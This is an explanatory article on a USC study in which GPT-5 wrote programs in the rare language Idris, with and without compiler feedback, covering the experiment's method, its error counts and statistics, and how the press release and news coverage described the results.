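# How GPT-5 came to write working code in Idris, an obscure programming language

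## What was reported, and what Idris is

In early 2026 Minda Li, an undergraduate at the University of Southern California (USC), and her adviser Bhaskar Krishnamachari reported that GPT-5, a large language model made by OpenAI, solved 22 of 56 exercises in the little-used programming language Idris with one try at each. When Li fed the error messages from failed programs back to the model and asked for a correction, up to 20 times per exercise, GPT-5 solved 54.

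According to *The AI That Taught Itself*, USC's press release about the work (Gruet, 2026), Li had done research since her first year at the university, and she designed and ran the experiments. Krishnamachari, a professor of electrical and computer engineering with a joint appointment in computer science, says in the release that a year or two ago people would have called an AI model only as good as its data, but that AI tools can now "transcend their initial training". His claim is about AI tools in general, while the evidence for it here is one model's work on 56 exercises in one language. Whether the figures support it depends on how much Idris was in GPT-5's training data, and on whether repairing a program with the help of error messages counts as learning.

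### From conference paper to headline

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a post titled *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), about half a year before the paper appeared. Li and Krishnamachari wrote the paper for SoutheastCon, an annual engineering conference organised by IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. Submissions were due by 6 January 2026, and IEEE promised decisions by 28 January. The review was double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. The call for papers invited work on everything from power grids to engineering education. The paper passed peer review, but at a general engineering conference rather than one for specialists in machine learning or programming languages.

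The paper went online as a preprint in February. USC published Gruet's release on 9 March, a few days before the conference opened in Huntsville, Alabama. The release gives the conference dates as 12 to 15 March, but IEEE's call gives them as 13 to 15 March. Press coverage followed, including Nicole Kobie's ITPro article *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*, which takes its quotations from the release.

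The claim that the AI taught itself comes from the headline of the press release, and it is stronger than most of the wording in the paper. Li and Krishnamachari write about "inference-time adaptation", meaning that a model adjusts its answers while people use it. They write that GPT-5 closed the gap between Idris and better-known languages "without additional training", and that feedback from a compiler can help in "unlocking" what a model is able to do. They also ask whether GPT-5 can acquire proficiency in an unfamiliar language, which is closer to the headline.

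The body of the release is less consistent than its headline. Gruet writes that the method took GPT-5 "well past what its training data alone would ever allow", but further down she describes it as "unlocking capability that was always there but inaccessible". The second description is close to the paper and hard to reconcile with the first. The illustration, made with the image generator Midjourney, shows a humanoid robot reading a book. According to a notice at the foot of the page, the text may include AI-assisted content, which is another reason to attribute only the direct quotations to the researchers. One of these is "transcend their initial training", which is Krishnamachari's phrase and not a publicist's.

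The ITPro article added the phrase "baffling researchers" in its subheading, but neither researcher expresses bafflement in the quotations below it. Li did express surprise. "I thought we'd probably get a 10% jump," she told Gruet, and she had not expected that recompiling and retrying would be enough to reach 96%. The feedback loop added 32 solved exercises, whereas she was expecting five or six if she meant ten percentage points above the first-try score.

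Kobie's article misdescribes the experiment in two ways. She writes that GPT-5 had 20 chances "per error", but the release gives the limit as 20 per problem. Since one program can contain many errors, her version would allow far more attempts than GPT-5 had. She also writes that most of the researchers had never heard of Idris, though there were only two and neither had. More seriously, both the release and the article omit Li and Krishnamachari's warning in the paper that solutions to the exercises, or code much like them, may have been in GPT-5's training data.

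### Training, compilers and tests

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model over huge amounts of text, compares each prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more probable. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding good answers. Patterns that appear often in the training text, such as the conventions of the popular programming language Python, affect the weights more than rare patterns do, so people usually expect a model to write rare programming languages badly.

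Once training ends, the weights stay fixed throughout the period of use, which researchers call inference time. A user's prompt can include documents, earlier attempts and error messages as well as a question, and all of it can influence the answer without changing the weights. A University of Edinburgh commentary on the release of GPT-5 listed among the model's limits that it "cannot learn from its own experience". So in Li's experiment, GPT-5 started each exercise with nothing carried over from those it had already solved. Gruet reports that Li wants to change this in future work.

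A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can carry out. It first checks that punctuation and keywords are in permitted places, that every name refers to something the programmer has defined or imported, and that each function receives the type of value it needs, such as a number rather than text. If a check fails, the compiler returns a message giving the location and kind of error, and it normally produces no runnable program.

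Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so programmers also use test cases, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Exercism, the practice website from which Li took her 56 exercises, has a task called Accumulate that asks for a function to apply an operation, such as doubling, to every item in a list. A solution that calls an undefined function won't compile, but one that always returns an empty list will compile in most languages, because an empty list is still a list. It will fail a test that supplies 1, 2 and 3 and expects 2, 4 and 6. The Idris Community's tutorial *Length-Indexed Lists* discusses this same faulty function.

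A compiler message usually helps a programmer more than a failed test does, because it points to a line and describes what is wrong with it. A failed test shows only that the answer was wrong for a certain input, so the programmer still has to work out why.

### Idris and dependent types

Edwin Brady, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, first released Idris in 2007 and described its design in *Idris, a General Purpose Dependently Typed Programming Language* (2013). He named it after a singing dragon in *Ivor the Engine*, a British children's television programme of the 1970s. Idris is a functional language, so its programs consist mainly of functions that compute results from their inputs, rather than commands that change stored data, as in many other languages.

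The language has stayed small. In the Idris documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the developers of the original version call it "primarily a research tool" with "lots of missing libraries". They say nobody works on it full time and advise against building a business around it. Its successor, Idris 2, reached version 0.8.0 in October 2025.

Much of Idris's syntax resembles that of Haskell, an older and better-known functional language, but some of the differences are easy to miss. Idris uses a single colon to state a function's type and a double colon to add an item to the front of a list, while Haskell does the reverse. Idris also requires a stated type for every function, as the Idris 2 documentation's *Types and Functions* explains, and a function must generally be defined earlier in the file than the code that uses it. A programmer used to Haskell can therefore write Idris that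 looks right but does not compile, and the same is presumably true of a language model trained on much more Haskell than Idris.

Dependent types set Idris apart from Haskell. In most languages, types and values are separate. The Idris 2 documentation's *Introduction* gives the example of `Int`, the type of whole numbers, and 42, a value of that type. A dependent type is a type that can mention a value. The standard example is a list whose length is part of its type, called a vector in Idris. `Vect n t` is the type of a vector of `n` items of type `t`.

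Joining a list of length n to a list of length m gives a list of length n + m. In Idris a programmer can put that fact into the type of the joining function:

```
append : Vect n t -> Vect m t -> Vect (n + m) t
append []          right = right
append (x :: rest) right = x :: append rest right
```

The first line declares that the function takes a vector of length n and a vector of length m and returns a vector of length n + m. The second line handles an empty first list. Here n is 0 and the result is the second list, whose length m equals 0 + m, as required. The third line handles a first list made up of an item `x` followed by a remainder called `rest`. If `rest` has length k, then n is k + 1. The function joins `rest` to the second list, which gives length k + m, and puts `x` in front, which gives k + m + 1. That equals n + m, so the compiler accepts the definition. It has checked the lengths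 for lists of every size without running the program.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly types `rest` twice at the end of the third line, so that the function joins the remainder of the first list to itself. The Idris 2 documentation includes this mistake and the compiler's response. The message gives the line and column, shows that the compiler was trying to match k + k with k + m, and reports a mismatch between k and m, which makes the fix nearly obvious. If the type specified only that the function takes two lists and returns a list, the faulty version would compile, and only a test could expose the mistake.

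The same device catches a function that always returns an empty list. The Idris Community tutorial points out that the empty answer no longer compiles if the function's type requires a vector as long as the one it receives. But the compiler checks only what the type states. A function that doubled every number and reversed the order would return a vector of the right length and still fail its test. Idris also has ordinary lists without a recorded length, and with those the compiler accepts the empty answer, as it would in another language.

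Idris error messages are not always as clear as the one about k and m. According to the tutorial, they can be long and hard to understand, especially for newcomers. One common cause is that several functions share a name. The compiler then tries each possible meaning in turn and, if none fits, lists every failure. Problems with names turned out to matter more for GPT-5 than dependent types did. By the paper's count, most of its errors on the first-try exercises involved missing, ambiguous or inaccessible names, and very few involved mismatched types.

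Idris is in one respect well suited to an experiment with error messages, because its designers expect programmers to work by going back and forth with the compiler. A programmer can leave part of a function blank, mark the gap with a question mark and a name, and have the compiler report which type of value belongs there and which variables are available to build it from. The Idris project's *Example* page lists a 2019 conference talk titled *Programming as a Conversation*. GPT-5 took the programmer's role in Li's feedback loop.

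### Why the authors chose a language they could not read

Li and Krishnamachari chose Idris for its obscurity, not for any of these features. They found it by searching the web together in Krishnamachari's office for "a language so obscure that we hadn't heard of it", as he told Gruet. Neither had ever written Idris code, and he admitted that they could not tell correct code from incorrect.

Idris's obscurity matters because a model has less code to recall in it than in Python, so a gain is harder to attribute to memory. Researchers call languages with little public code low-resource. The category also includes COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, which still run essential services. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026, reports that the company's newer models are better at building and migrating software in these three languages.

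Researchers who know a programming language can accidentally help a model by phrasing a prompt so that it hints at how to fix the code. Li and Krishnamachari did not know Idris, so Li could hardly have given GPT-5 such hints. Any correct information about Idris that GPT-5 received during the experiment came from the exercises, the reference material she supplied, the compiler and the tests. But because neither researcher could judge the programs, they had to rely on the compiler and the tests.

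Their test of obscurity also measured what two engineers had heard of, which doesn't show what OpenAI had collected as training data. When OpenAI released GPT-5, Idris had been public for 18 years and had official manuals, Brady's textbook *Type-Driven Development with Idris*, and a set of exercises on Exercism.

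## The experiment, step by step

Li and Krishnamachari (2026) write in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* that they came across Exercism while looking for rarely used languages, and chose Idris from the 78 languages on the site. In 2025 Exercism's Idris page listed 56 exercises and 102 students. The researchers used every Idris exercise except the introductory "Hello, World!", so they could not favour exercises that suited their method.

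### From exercise to query

An Exercism download contains the instructions, a file with a few starting lines of code, and the tests. Li downloaded all 56 exercises and used a short Python program to turn each one into a query. Each query began with a sentence asking GPT-5 to write an Idris program and return it in JSON, a text format that stores data under labels. The instructions and starting lines followed. A second program sent each query to GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface, extracted the code from the reply and saved it in the exercise's file. Li then submitted the file to Exercism and noted whether it passed.

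The queries included the exercises' full instructions, which Exercism's volunteers wrote for people. The query for Accumulate, an exercise about applying an operation to every item in a list, includes the contributors' user names and a suggestion to look at the test suite for the function's expected type. GPT-5 could not do this on its first try because the query did not include the tests, so it had to take the function's name and type from the starting lines. In the Accumulate query, the only one the paper prints, those lines also contain a complete solution, which is relevant to how much Idris the model had already seen.

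Li and Krishnamachari count an exercise as solved only if the program passes all of Exercism's tests for it, so a program that fails one test counts the same as one that does not compile. They name the model only as GPT-5, or GPT-5.0 in the table of results, and give no settings, such as how much reasoning it could do before answering. The preprint also omits the web address of their code because of double-blind review. Another team could follow the paper's procedure but could not repeat the runs exactly.

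### First-try scores in three languages

With one answer per exercise and no feedback, GPT-5 solved 22 of the 56 Idris exercises (39%). For comparison, Li also gave it the Python and Erlang versions of the same exercises, where Exercism offered them. It solved 45 of 50 in Python (90%) and 35 of 47 in Erlang (74%), a functional language that is much more common than Idris.

The three percentages don't cover exactly the same exercises, because the paper reports the Idris score only for the full 56, six of which have no Python counterpart. This difference can't explain much of the gap. GPT-5 solved 22 Idris exercises in total, so it solved between 16 and 22 of the 50 shared ones, depending on how many of the other six it solved. That is 32% to 44%, far below its 90% in Python.

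GPT-5 also failed differently in Python. All of its Python programs compiled, and the five failures came from wrong answers in the tests. Compiling is easier in Python, which checks little more than grammar before a program runs. A call to a function that doesn't exist stops an Idris program from compiling, but in Python it causes an error only when the program reaches that line.

### Error messages and manuals

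Li then tried several ways of helping GPT-5 with the exercises it had failed. She tested each method separately on the same set of failures, so each score is the 22 first-try successes plus the failed exercises that the method then solved. Adding the gains together would count some exercises more than once.

The simplest method used the messages that Exercism returns when a submitted program fails. Li copied the message into a new query and told GPT-5 to correct the problem. One round brought the score to 27, and allowing up to five rounds did not raise it further.

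Li and Krishnamachari describe these messages as failed test cases, but a program that doesn't compile can't be tested. For many of the exercises, the message must have been about the failed compilation. They print no example, so it is unclear how much of the compiler's own output reached GPT-5 this way.

For the second method, GPT-5 wrote a guide to its own mistakes. Li collected all the errors from the first round of testing and had GPT-5 sort them into categories, such as syntax errors, missing libraries and logical mistakes. GPT-5 described each category, counted the cases and explained why the error arises in Idris. It then turned this material into a manual of common pitfalls and good practice.

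Li put the manual in a vector store, a database that splits a document into passages and represents each as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. For each exercise, the system found the passages closest to the query and added them to the prompt. With this help, GPT-5 scored 30. Because the manual came from GPT-5's errors on the same exercises, it may help less on new ones.

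The third method replaced GPT-5's guide with an official Idris reference manual, stored and searched in the same way, and the score rose to 34. Li and Krishnamachari conclude that general documentation gave GPT-5 useful context but did not correct the particular errors in its programs. This is probably partly because GPT-5 consulted the manual before writing its program, so the search could use the subject of the exercise but not the errors GPT-5 would make. For example, a search based on an exercise about a conversation with a teenager is unlikely to find the passage on a particular piece of punctuation.

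### The 20-round loop

For the last method, Li compiled and tested the programs on her own computer and returned the results to GPT-5. The loop ran as follows for each exercise that GPT-5 had failed on the first try:

1. Ask GPT-5 for a program that solves the exercise.
2. Compile the program with the Idris compiler.
3. If it does not compile, put the compiler's messages into a new prompt, tell GPT-5 to fix those errors, and go back to step 2 with the new program.
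4. If it compiles, run all the tests that came with the exercise.
5. If any test fails, put the test output into a new prompt, ask for a correction, and go back to step 2.
6. If every test passes, stop and submit the program to Exercism.
7. If 20 rounds go by without success, stop and count the exercise as unsolved.

The limit of 20 covered compiler errors and failed tests together. Each correction after a failed test went through the compiler again, because it could introduce new compiler errors. A program was finished when it compiled and passed the tests, so GPT-5 did not have to decide this itself.

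Each part of this procedure existed before. Li and Krishnamachari cite earlier work, including LLMLOOP, a 2025 tool that automated the cycle of writing, compiling and testing programs. They describe their contribution as a first measurement of GPT-5 on Exercism's Idris exercises and a comparison of several kinds of help.

The loop brought the score to 54. The table compares this score with those of the other methods and gives a 95% interval for each, a measure of uncertainty explained at the end of this section.

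| Help given to GPT-5 | Solved, of 56 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first try) | 22 | 39% | 28–52% |
| Exercism's messages, one round | 27 | 48% | 36–61% |
| Exercism's messages, up to five rounds | 27 | 48% | 36–61% |
| Manual of GPT-5's own errors | 30 | 54% | 41–66% |
| Idris reference manual | 34 | 61% | 48–72% |
| Compiler and test loop, up to 20 rounds | 54 | 96% | 88–99% |

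With the loop, GPT-5 solved 32 exercises that it had failed at first. Exercism's messages and the two manuals added 5, 8 and 12 solutions to its initial total, which makes at most 25 different exercises. At least seven exercises were therefore solved only with the loop. According to the paper, these were mostly the ones that took the most rounds. The loop also allowed four times as many rounds as any other method, so it is unclear whether the compiler's messages or the extra attempts made the difference.

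### Bob, from first failure to success

The paper follows one exercise, called Bob, from a failed first try to a working program. Bob is a teenager who has five fixed replies. He answers "Sure." to a question and "Whoa, chill out!" to shouting, which the exercise defines as writing in capitals. A shouted question and silence each get their own reply, and anything else gets "Whatever."

GPT-5's first program looked reasonable but did not compile. Li and Krishnamachari blame mistaken assumptions about Idris's syntax and standard library, and print one line of the program: `| otherwise = "Whatever."`. That line is correct Haskell. A Haskell programmer can split a function into cases by writing a vertical bar, a condition and a result for each, and `otherwise` marks the case that applies when no condition holds. Haskell programmers call these conditions guards. With only two of Bob's replies,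 such a function might look like this:

```
response remark
  | isYell remark = "Whoa, chill out!"
  | otherwise     = "Whatever."
```

Idris has no guards of this kind, as Jan, a member of the Idris mailing list, explained to another user. He showed a Haskell function of the same shape, with a guard that tests whether a number is above 20 and an `otherwise` line below it, next to an Idris version that uses the `with` rule instead.

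The vertical bar belongs to that construct in Idris. According to Idris 2's *Views and the “with” rule*, `with` lets a function calculate an intermediate value and then choose a case according to the result. The bar separates the function's ordinary arguments from the pattern that the intermediate value must match. In the following example the function adds 1 to `n` and returns true if the result is 2:

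```
foo : Int -> Bool
foo n with (n + 1)
  _ | 2 = True
  _ | _ = False
```

An Idris compiler therefore parses the bar in a Haskell guard as part of a `with` construct. In Idris 2, this happens in *module Idris.Parser*, the part of the compiler that checks a program's grammar. After reading a function's name and arguments, the parser counts the patterns that follow a bar. There should be none outside a `with` block, but a guard supplies one. The parser stops at the first guard, before the `otherwise` line, with an error that begins "Wrong number of 'with' arguments" and includes the expected count, 0, and the actual count, 1.

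The paper doesn't include the message that GPT-5 received. If it was this one, it was only a partial hint. It gives the location of the error, but it refers to `with`, a word that need not appear in the program, and it doesn't show what to write instead. To use it, GPT-5 would have had to work out that the bars caused the error and know another way to write the cases.

GPT-5 found one by switching to `if`, `then` and `else`, which Idris does have. The short function above becomes:

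```
response remark =
  if isYell remark then "Whoa, chill out!"
  else "Whatever."
```

The final program removes spaces from the ends of the remark, then checks which of the five replies applies. It checks for silence first, and for a shouted question before ordinary shouting, because a shouted question also counts as shouting. GPT-5 also removed imports that Idris did not support and wrote its own functions for examining characters. After five rounds the program compiled and passed all the tests. Li and Krishnamachari show the first and last programs but not the ones in between, so readers can't match each correction to the message that prompted it.

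They also don't say where the `otherwise` line came from. Haskell is the most likely source because Idris resembles it so closely, though a few related languages, such as PureScript, use the same notation.

### What the compiler objected to

Bob's first program had several of the most common faults. The paper includes a count of all the error messages from the first-try programs, 469 in total. Of these, 114 were not compiler errors at all but messages from the Exercism platform and by-products of running the programs. The other 355 break down as follows:

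| Compiler error | Number | Share of 355 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 123 | 35% |
| Ambiguous elaboration | 111 | 31% |
| Private or inaccessible name | 36 | 10% |
| General syntax error | 33 | 9% |
| Missing `else` | 22 | 6% |
| Module not found | 15 | 4% |
| Type mismatch | 11 | 3% |
| All others | 4 | 1% |

An undefined name is a word that the compiler cannot connect to any definition. The general function for applying an operation to everything in a structure is `fmap` in Haskell but `map` in Idris, according to the Idris project's guide for Haskell programmers. An Idris program that calls `fmap` therefore fails. A correct name also fails if the program hasn't imported the module that defines it. For example, a program has to import Idris 2's `Data.List` module before using `snoc`, which adds an item to the end of a list.

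These errors are usually easy to fix once the compiler points them out. Its messages are defined in Idris 2's *module Core.Core* and can include a line beginning "Did you mean", followed by one or more similarly spelled names. If a program calls `fmap`, that line could give the name needed to fix the error.

Ambiguous elaboration is almost the opposite problem, in which a name has too many possible meanings. Elaboration is the step where the compiler works out the full meaning of a program, including which definition each name refers to. Suppose GPT-5 writes a function called `isDigit` to test whether a character is a digit, but the standard library already has a function with that name. Both take a character and return true or false, so the compiler can't use their types to choose between them. It stops and lists the candidates. The programmer can rename the new function or put its module's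 name in front, as in `Bob.isDigit`.

Besides Haskell, the original version of Idris may be a source of such mistakes. Some of the Idris code and documentation on the internet is for that version, but the exercises use Idris 2, since Exercism's command for running the tests, `pack test`, relies on an Idris 2 tool. According to Idris 2's *Changes since Idris 1*, the new version moved many functions out of the prelude, the module that every program imports automatically, and into separate libraries. Its compiler also does less than the old one to work out which of several functions a name refers to. A program in the style of Idris 1 can therefore produce both undefined and ambiguous names in Idris 2. The paper doesn't say how many of GPT-5's errors had this cause, or which version the reference manual described.

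Errors about private names occur when code uses a name that another module doesn't export. Idris 2's *Modules and Namespaces* explains that every name in a module is private unless the programmer marks it with `export`. If GPT-5 left out the `export` above Bob's `response` function, the file would compile by itself, but the test program could not call the function. A program that tries to use a library's internal functions fails for the same reason.

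Syntax errors are breaches of the grammar, such as the misplaced bar in Bob. Li and Krishnamachari count one kind separately, an `if` without an `else`. In Python, `if` is a command, and the program moves on when the condition is false. In Idris, an `if` has to produce a value either way, so Idris 2's parser requires an `else`. They connect this mistake with do-notation, a way of writing a series of actions one below another. Idris code in do-notation looks much like Python, which may explain GPT-5's mistake.

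Importing a library that does not exist causes a "module not found" error. For instance, Haskell programmers import `Data.Char` to work with characters, but Idris 2 has no standard module by that name and keeps its basic character functions in the prelude.

A type mismatch can also come from a Haskell habit. In Haskell a string is a list of characters, so any function for lists also works on strings. Idris strings are not lists, so a program that passes one to a list function fails until the programmer converts the string with `unpack`. This kind of mismatch doesn't involve dependent types, unlike a mismatch between the lengths of two vectors. The paper counts both kinds in the same category, so the 11 type mismatches may include few or no errors about dependent types.

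Undefined and ambiguous names make up 234 of the 355 compiler errors, or 66%. Adding private names and missing modules brings the share to 80%, and adding syntax errors brings it to about 96%. Li and Krishnamachari conclude that GPT-5 struggled mainly with "surface-level semantic and structural issues" rather than with reasoning about types.

However, the count covers error messages rather than separate mistakes, and one missing import can produce many messages. The compiler reported about ten errors for each exercise that GPT-5 failed. It also checks grammar before names and types, so a syntax error can hide all the other errors in a file, and an undefined name can prevent the compiler from checking the types around it. Some type errors may have appeared only in later rounds, after GPT-5 had fixed the names, and the paper doesn't include a count for those rounds.

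The exercises may also have required few dependent types. The paper prints two of them, and neither uses dependent types in its main function. `accumulate` works on ordinary lists, and `response` takes a string and returns a string. The low number of type mismatches is good evidence that dependent types were not what held GPT-5 back on these exercises, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 can handle dependent types when a task needs them.

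### Where the rounds went

Li and Krishnamachari also counted how many rounds of the loop dealt with compiler errors and how many with failed tests. In the exercises that took longest, most rounds dealt with compiler errors. GPT-5 typically needed many corrections before the program compiled, and only a few more before it passed the tests. This fits the error count, because a program with the right method but the wrong vocabulary should work soon after it compiles.

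The paper's discussion of these rounds gives a slightly different explanation, naming Idris's "strict type system" as part of the main bottleneck. But the paper's error count is much better evidence that the compilation requirements in general were a bottleneck than that the type system in particular was.

Longer programs needed more rounds, but the link was weak. The authors fitted a straight line to the number of rounds and the number of lines of code:

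```
rounds ≈ 5.37 + 0.079 × lines of code
```

According to this formula, a 20-line program would take about 7 rounds and a 50-line program about 9. Ten extra lines add only 0.8 of a round. The correlation between length and rounds was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives an R² of about 0.14, which is the share of the variation in rounds that the line accounts for. The other 86% depended on other things, such as how the exercise was built or which parts of the library it needed.

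Even the weak correlation between program length and number of rounds is uncertain. If the calculation used the 33 exercises in the paper's charts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.63. Extra rounds may also have made the programs longer, in addition to longer programs needing more rounds. In Bob, for example, GPT-5 added its own character functions while correcting its code.

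Two exercises remained unsolved after 20 rounds. In both, GPT-5's attempted corrections caused new compiler errors in the helper functions, types and test program, and it never reached a stable version. The tests call the solution by a certain name and require a certain type, so a correction that changes either can stop the tests from compiling. The paper doesn't name the two exercises in its text or say whether more rounds would have helped.

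### How firm the figures are

The paper has a small inconsistency in how many of the 56 exercises GPT-5 solved on the first try. The reported score of 22 would leave 34 unsolved, but the text and charts refer to 33. The gains in the results table also imply a starting score of 23. Li and Krishnamachari list 4 additional exercises for Exercism's messages, 7 for the error manual, 11 for the reference manual and 31 for the loop, with total scores of 27, 30, 34 and 54.

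So the gains and the number of unsolved exercises fit a first-try score of 23, but the abstract and results give 22, which is also the basis for the 39% figure. Perhaps the authors reclassified one exercise and did not update every number, but they don't explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the conclusions. With 23, the first-try score would be 41%, and the loop would have added 31 exercises instead of 32.

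The small number of exercises is a larger source of uncertainty. If GPT-5 had worked on a different set of 56 exercises of the same kind, its score would have differed somewhat by chance. A 95% interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are compatible with the observed score. Statisticians calculate such intervals with a method that captures the true rate about 95 times out of 100. The paper reports none, but the scores are enough to work them out. For a share p of n exercises, the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

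```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) )  /  ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Here z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. For 22 of 56, p is 0.393, and the formula gives a range from about 28% to 52%. For 54 of 56, it gives about 88% to 99%. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks works badly for scores close to 100%, and would give an upper limit of 101% for 54 of 56.

The intervals for the first try and the loop are far apart, so chance in the choice of exercises can't explain the difference. The smaller gains are harder to judge. The interval for the reference manual, 48% to 72%, overlaps with the one for the first try. But all the methods were tested on the same exercises, and Li retried only the ones that GPT-5 had failed, so no method could score below the first try's 22. Any second attempt would probably have raised the score, even without a manual.

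The same formula gives a range of 79% to 96% for GPT-5's first-try score in Python. That range overlaps with the loop's score in Idris, which fits the authors' statement that the loop closed the gap between the languages. However, GPT-5 had up to 20 rounds of corrections in Idris and only one answer per exercise in Python. None of these intervals accounts for the way GPT-5's answers to the same query can vary, and the paper reports only one run of each method.

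## How little Idris GPT-5 had seen

OpenAI has not published a list of GPT-5's training data, so outsiders cannot look up how much Idris it contained. Li and Krishnamachari estimated the amount from the number of public Idris repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the largest website for publishing code. The table gives their repository counts, with GPT-5's first-try score for the three languages they tested.

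| Language | Repositories | Repositories per Idris repository | First-try score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forth | 2,255 | 1 | – |
| Idris | 2,275 | 1 | 39% |
| Agda | 3,049 | 1.3 | – |
| Racket | 22,655 | 10 | – |
| Erlang | 33,058 | 15 | 74% |
| Elixir | 121,841 | 54 | – |
| C++ | 6,182,683 | 2,718 | – |
| Python | 24,286,135 | 10,675 | 90% |

GPT-5 scored higher in the languages with more repositories, but not in proportion to their number. Python has about 735 times as many repositories as Erlang, and GPT-5 scored 16 percentage points higher in it. Erlang has only 15 times as many as Idris, but GPT-5 scored 35 percentage points higher in it. Perhaps extra examples help less once a model has seen enough of them. The Idris compiler is also much stricter than Python's or Erlang's. Three languages are too few to separate the effect of fewer examples from that of a stricter compiler.

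### What repository counts measure

A single repository can hold anything from a beginner's first program to the Idris 2 compiler, which is itself written in Idris. GitHub labels each repository with a main language, and a count based on that label misses Idris files in projects written mostly in another language. For example, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a learner's collection of Exercism solutions with tags for nine languages, including Idris, but gives its language as Haskell. Li and Krishnamachari don't explain how they counted.

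Idris code also appears in manuals, research papers, mailing lists and Brady's textbook, and OpenAI may have collected any of these. Developers may then delete duplicates and poor-quality files from what they collect, or repeat rare material in training.

None of this is likely to reverse a ratio of more than 10,000 to 1, so the counts are good evidence that Idris made up a tiny share of the code in GPT-5's training data. They are weaker evidence that the absolute amount was small. If the average Idris repository held 1,000 lines, all 2,275 would hold more than two million, which is probably more than most Idris users ever read.

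GPT-5's answers are better evidence that it had seen a fair amount of Idris. The queries contained only an exercise and a few starting lines, with no description of Idris's grammar or libraries, yet GPT-5 wrote 22 programs that compiled and passed every test. Some of these may have needed little more than Haskell with the colons changed, and at least one query contained the answer, but a model with no knowledge of Idris probably could not have written all 22.

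### Earlier work on scarce languages

By 2022, researchers were measuring the effect of scarce training data. In *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*, a talk at the trading firm Jane Street, Northeastern University computer scientist Arjun Guha recalls that the standard coding tests for language models then used only Python. He and his colleagues built MultiPL-E to test the same models in other languages.

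The MultiPL-E team started with existing Python problems, each with the opening line of a function, a description of its purpose, and tests the model could not see. Small programs translated the opening lines and tests into each of the other languages. If a language required stated types, as Rust does, the translator worked them out from the Python version. The team could then compare scores on the same problems across many languages. Codex, the OpenAI model that powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, solved about 45% of the problems in Python and far fewer in low-resource languages. Li and Krishnamachari cite MultiPL-E as confirming that a model's score in a language correlates strongly with the amount of that language in its training data.

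To make up for the shortage, Guha and other researchers then developed MultiPL-T, which uses code in well-known languages to generate new code in low-resource ones. They kept the programs that passed tests and trained models on them, and the models improved. Unlike Li's feedback loop, this method changes the models' weights.

Guha's more recent work uses problems that aren't tied to any programming language. The solution to each is a complete program that reads input and prints output in stated formats, so researchers can use the problems with any language they can compile and run. Training raised a small open model's score on a set of these problems in OCaml, a functional language, from about 10% to 17%.

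These methods make the amount of public code in a language a less reliable guide to how much of it a model was trained on. A company with a compiler and a set of tests can produce its own examples in a rare language, and they would not appear in any count of GitHub repositories. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this for Idris, but we can't rule it out from the number of Idris repositories.

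The best models now solve about 90% of MultiPL-E, according to Guha, and about 10% of the questions are faulty, so the test can barely measure further improvement. On the newer OCaml problems, GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, solved 72%. Guha considers these problems easy for a leading model, since most need only a few lines of code.

In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) tested nine models on OCaml homework from a university course, on fixing errors in programs students had submitted, and on questions about programming concepts. The three best models did well on all these tasks but solved far fewer homework problems than models solve in introductory Python and Java courses. The rarity of OCaml may not explain the whole difference, because homework in a functional programming course may be harder than introductory exercises.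 Differences in difficulty affect Li's comparison less because most of her exercises were the same in each language.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were particularly good at correcting syntax and type errors. This fits the Idris results, where GPT-5 often wrote an invalid program at first but could usually repair it later.

### A rare language with familiar relatives and problems

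A programming task can be unfamiliar to a model because the language has few public examples, because the language is unlike any the model has seen, or because the problem is new to it. Only the shortage of examples clearly applies to Idris.

Idris has close, well-documented relatives, above all Haskell. Much of what GPT-5 had learned about Haskell therefore applied to Idris, such as how to build a function from separate cases or process a list one item at a time. The resemblance also misled GPT-5, as probably happened in the Bob exercise. A fairer test of how GPT-5 handles a completely unfamiliar language would use one with no close relatives, such as one of the deliberately strange languages that programmers call esoteric.

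The problems were familiar too. Exercism's volunteers reuse many exercises across languages. The instructions for *Accumulate* in the language Raku match the ones in Li's Idris query, including the warning to avoid any ready-made "collect/map/fmap/whatchamacallit functionality". Most of the 56 exercises also exist in Python, where GPT-5 solved 90% on its first try. So in most cases it could already find a method that worked but lacked a way to express it in Idris.

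In his talk, Guha describes an experiment on how a model can apply the same method in different languages. He used Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers of calculation. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Guha gave the model about 150 problems twice, first asking for a Python program and then for an OCaml program, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt.

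He then plotted the activations in two dimensions. The Python and OCaml versions of a problem nearly overlapped in the early layers and separated in later ones. Guha calculated the average difference between the Python and OCaml activations and added it to the activations while the model worked on prompts that named no language. The model normally answered such prompts in Python, but in the examples he showed, it now answered in OCaml.

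The result suggests that this model represents the choice of programming language somewhat independently of the problem. If GPT-5 works in a similar way, it could use what it learned from Python solutions when writing Idris. But GPT-5 is a much larger model, and OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect its activations, so nobody has been able to repeat the experiment on it.

### Old and new versions of Idris

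Some of the Idris that GPT-5 saw was out of date. According to the Idris project's *Download* page, nobody maintains Idris 1 any more, but code written for it remains on the internet. The learner's collection in Ecosyste.ms's index, for instance, last changed in March 2018, before the release of Idris 2. GitHub's language label doesn't distinguish between the versions, so the 2,275 repositories presumably include a lot of Idris 1.

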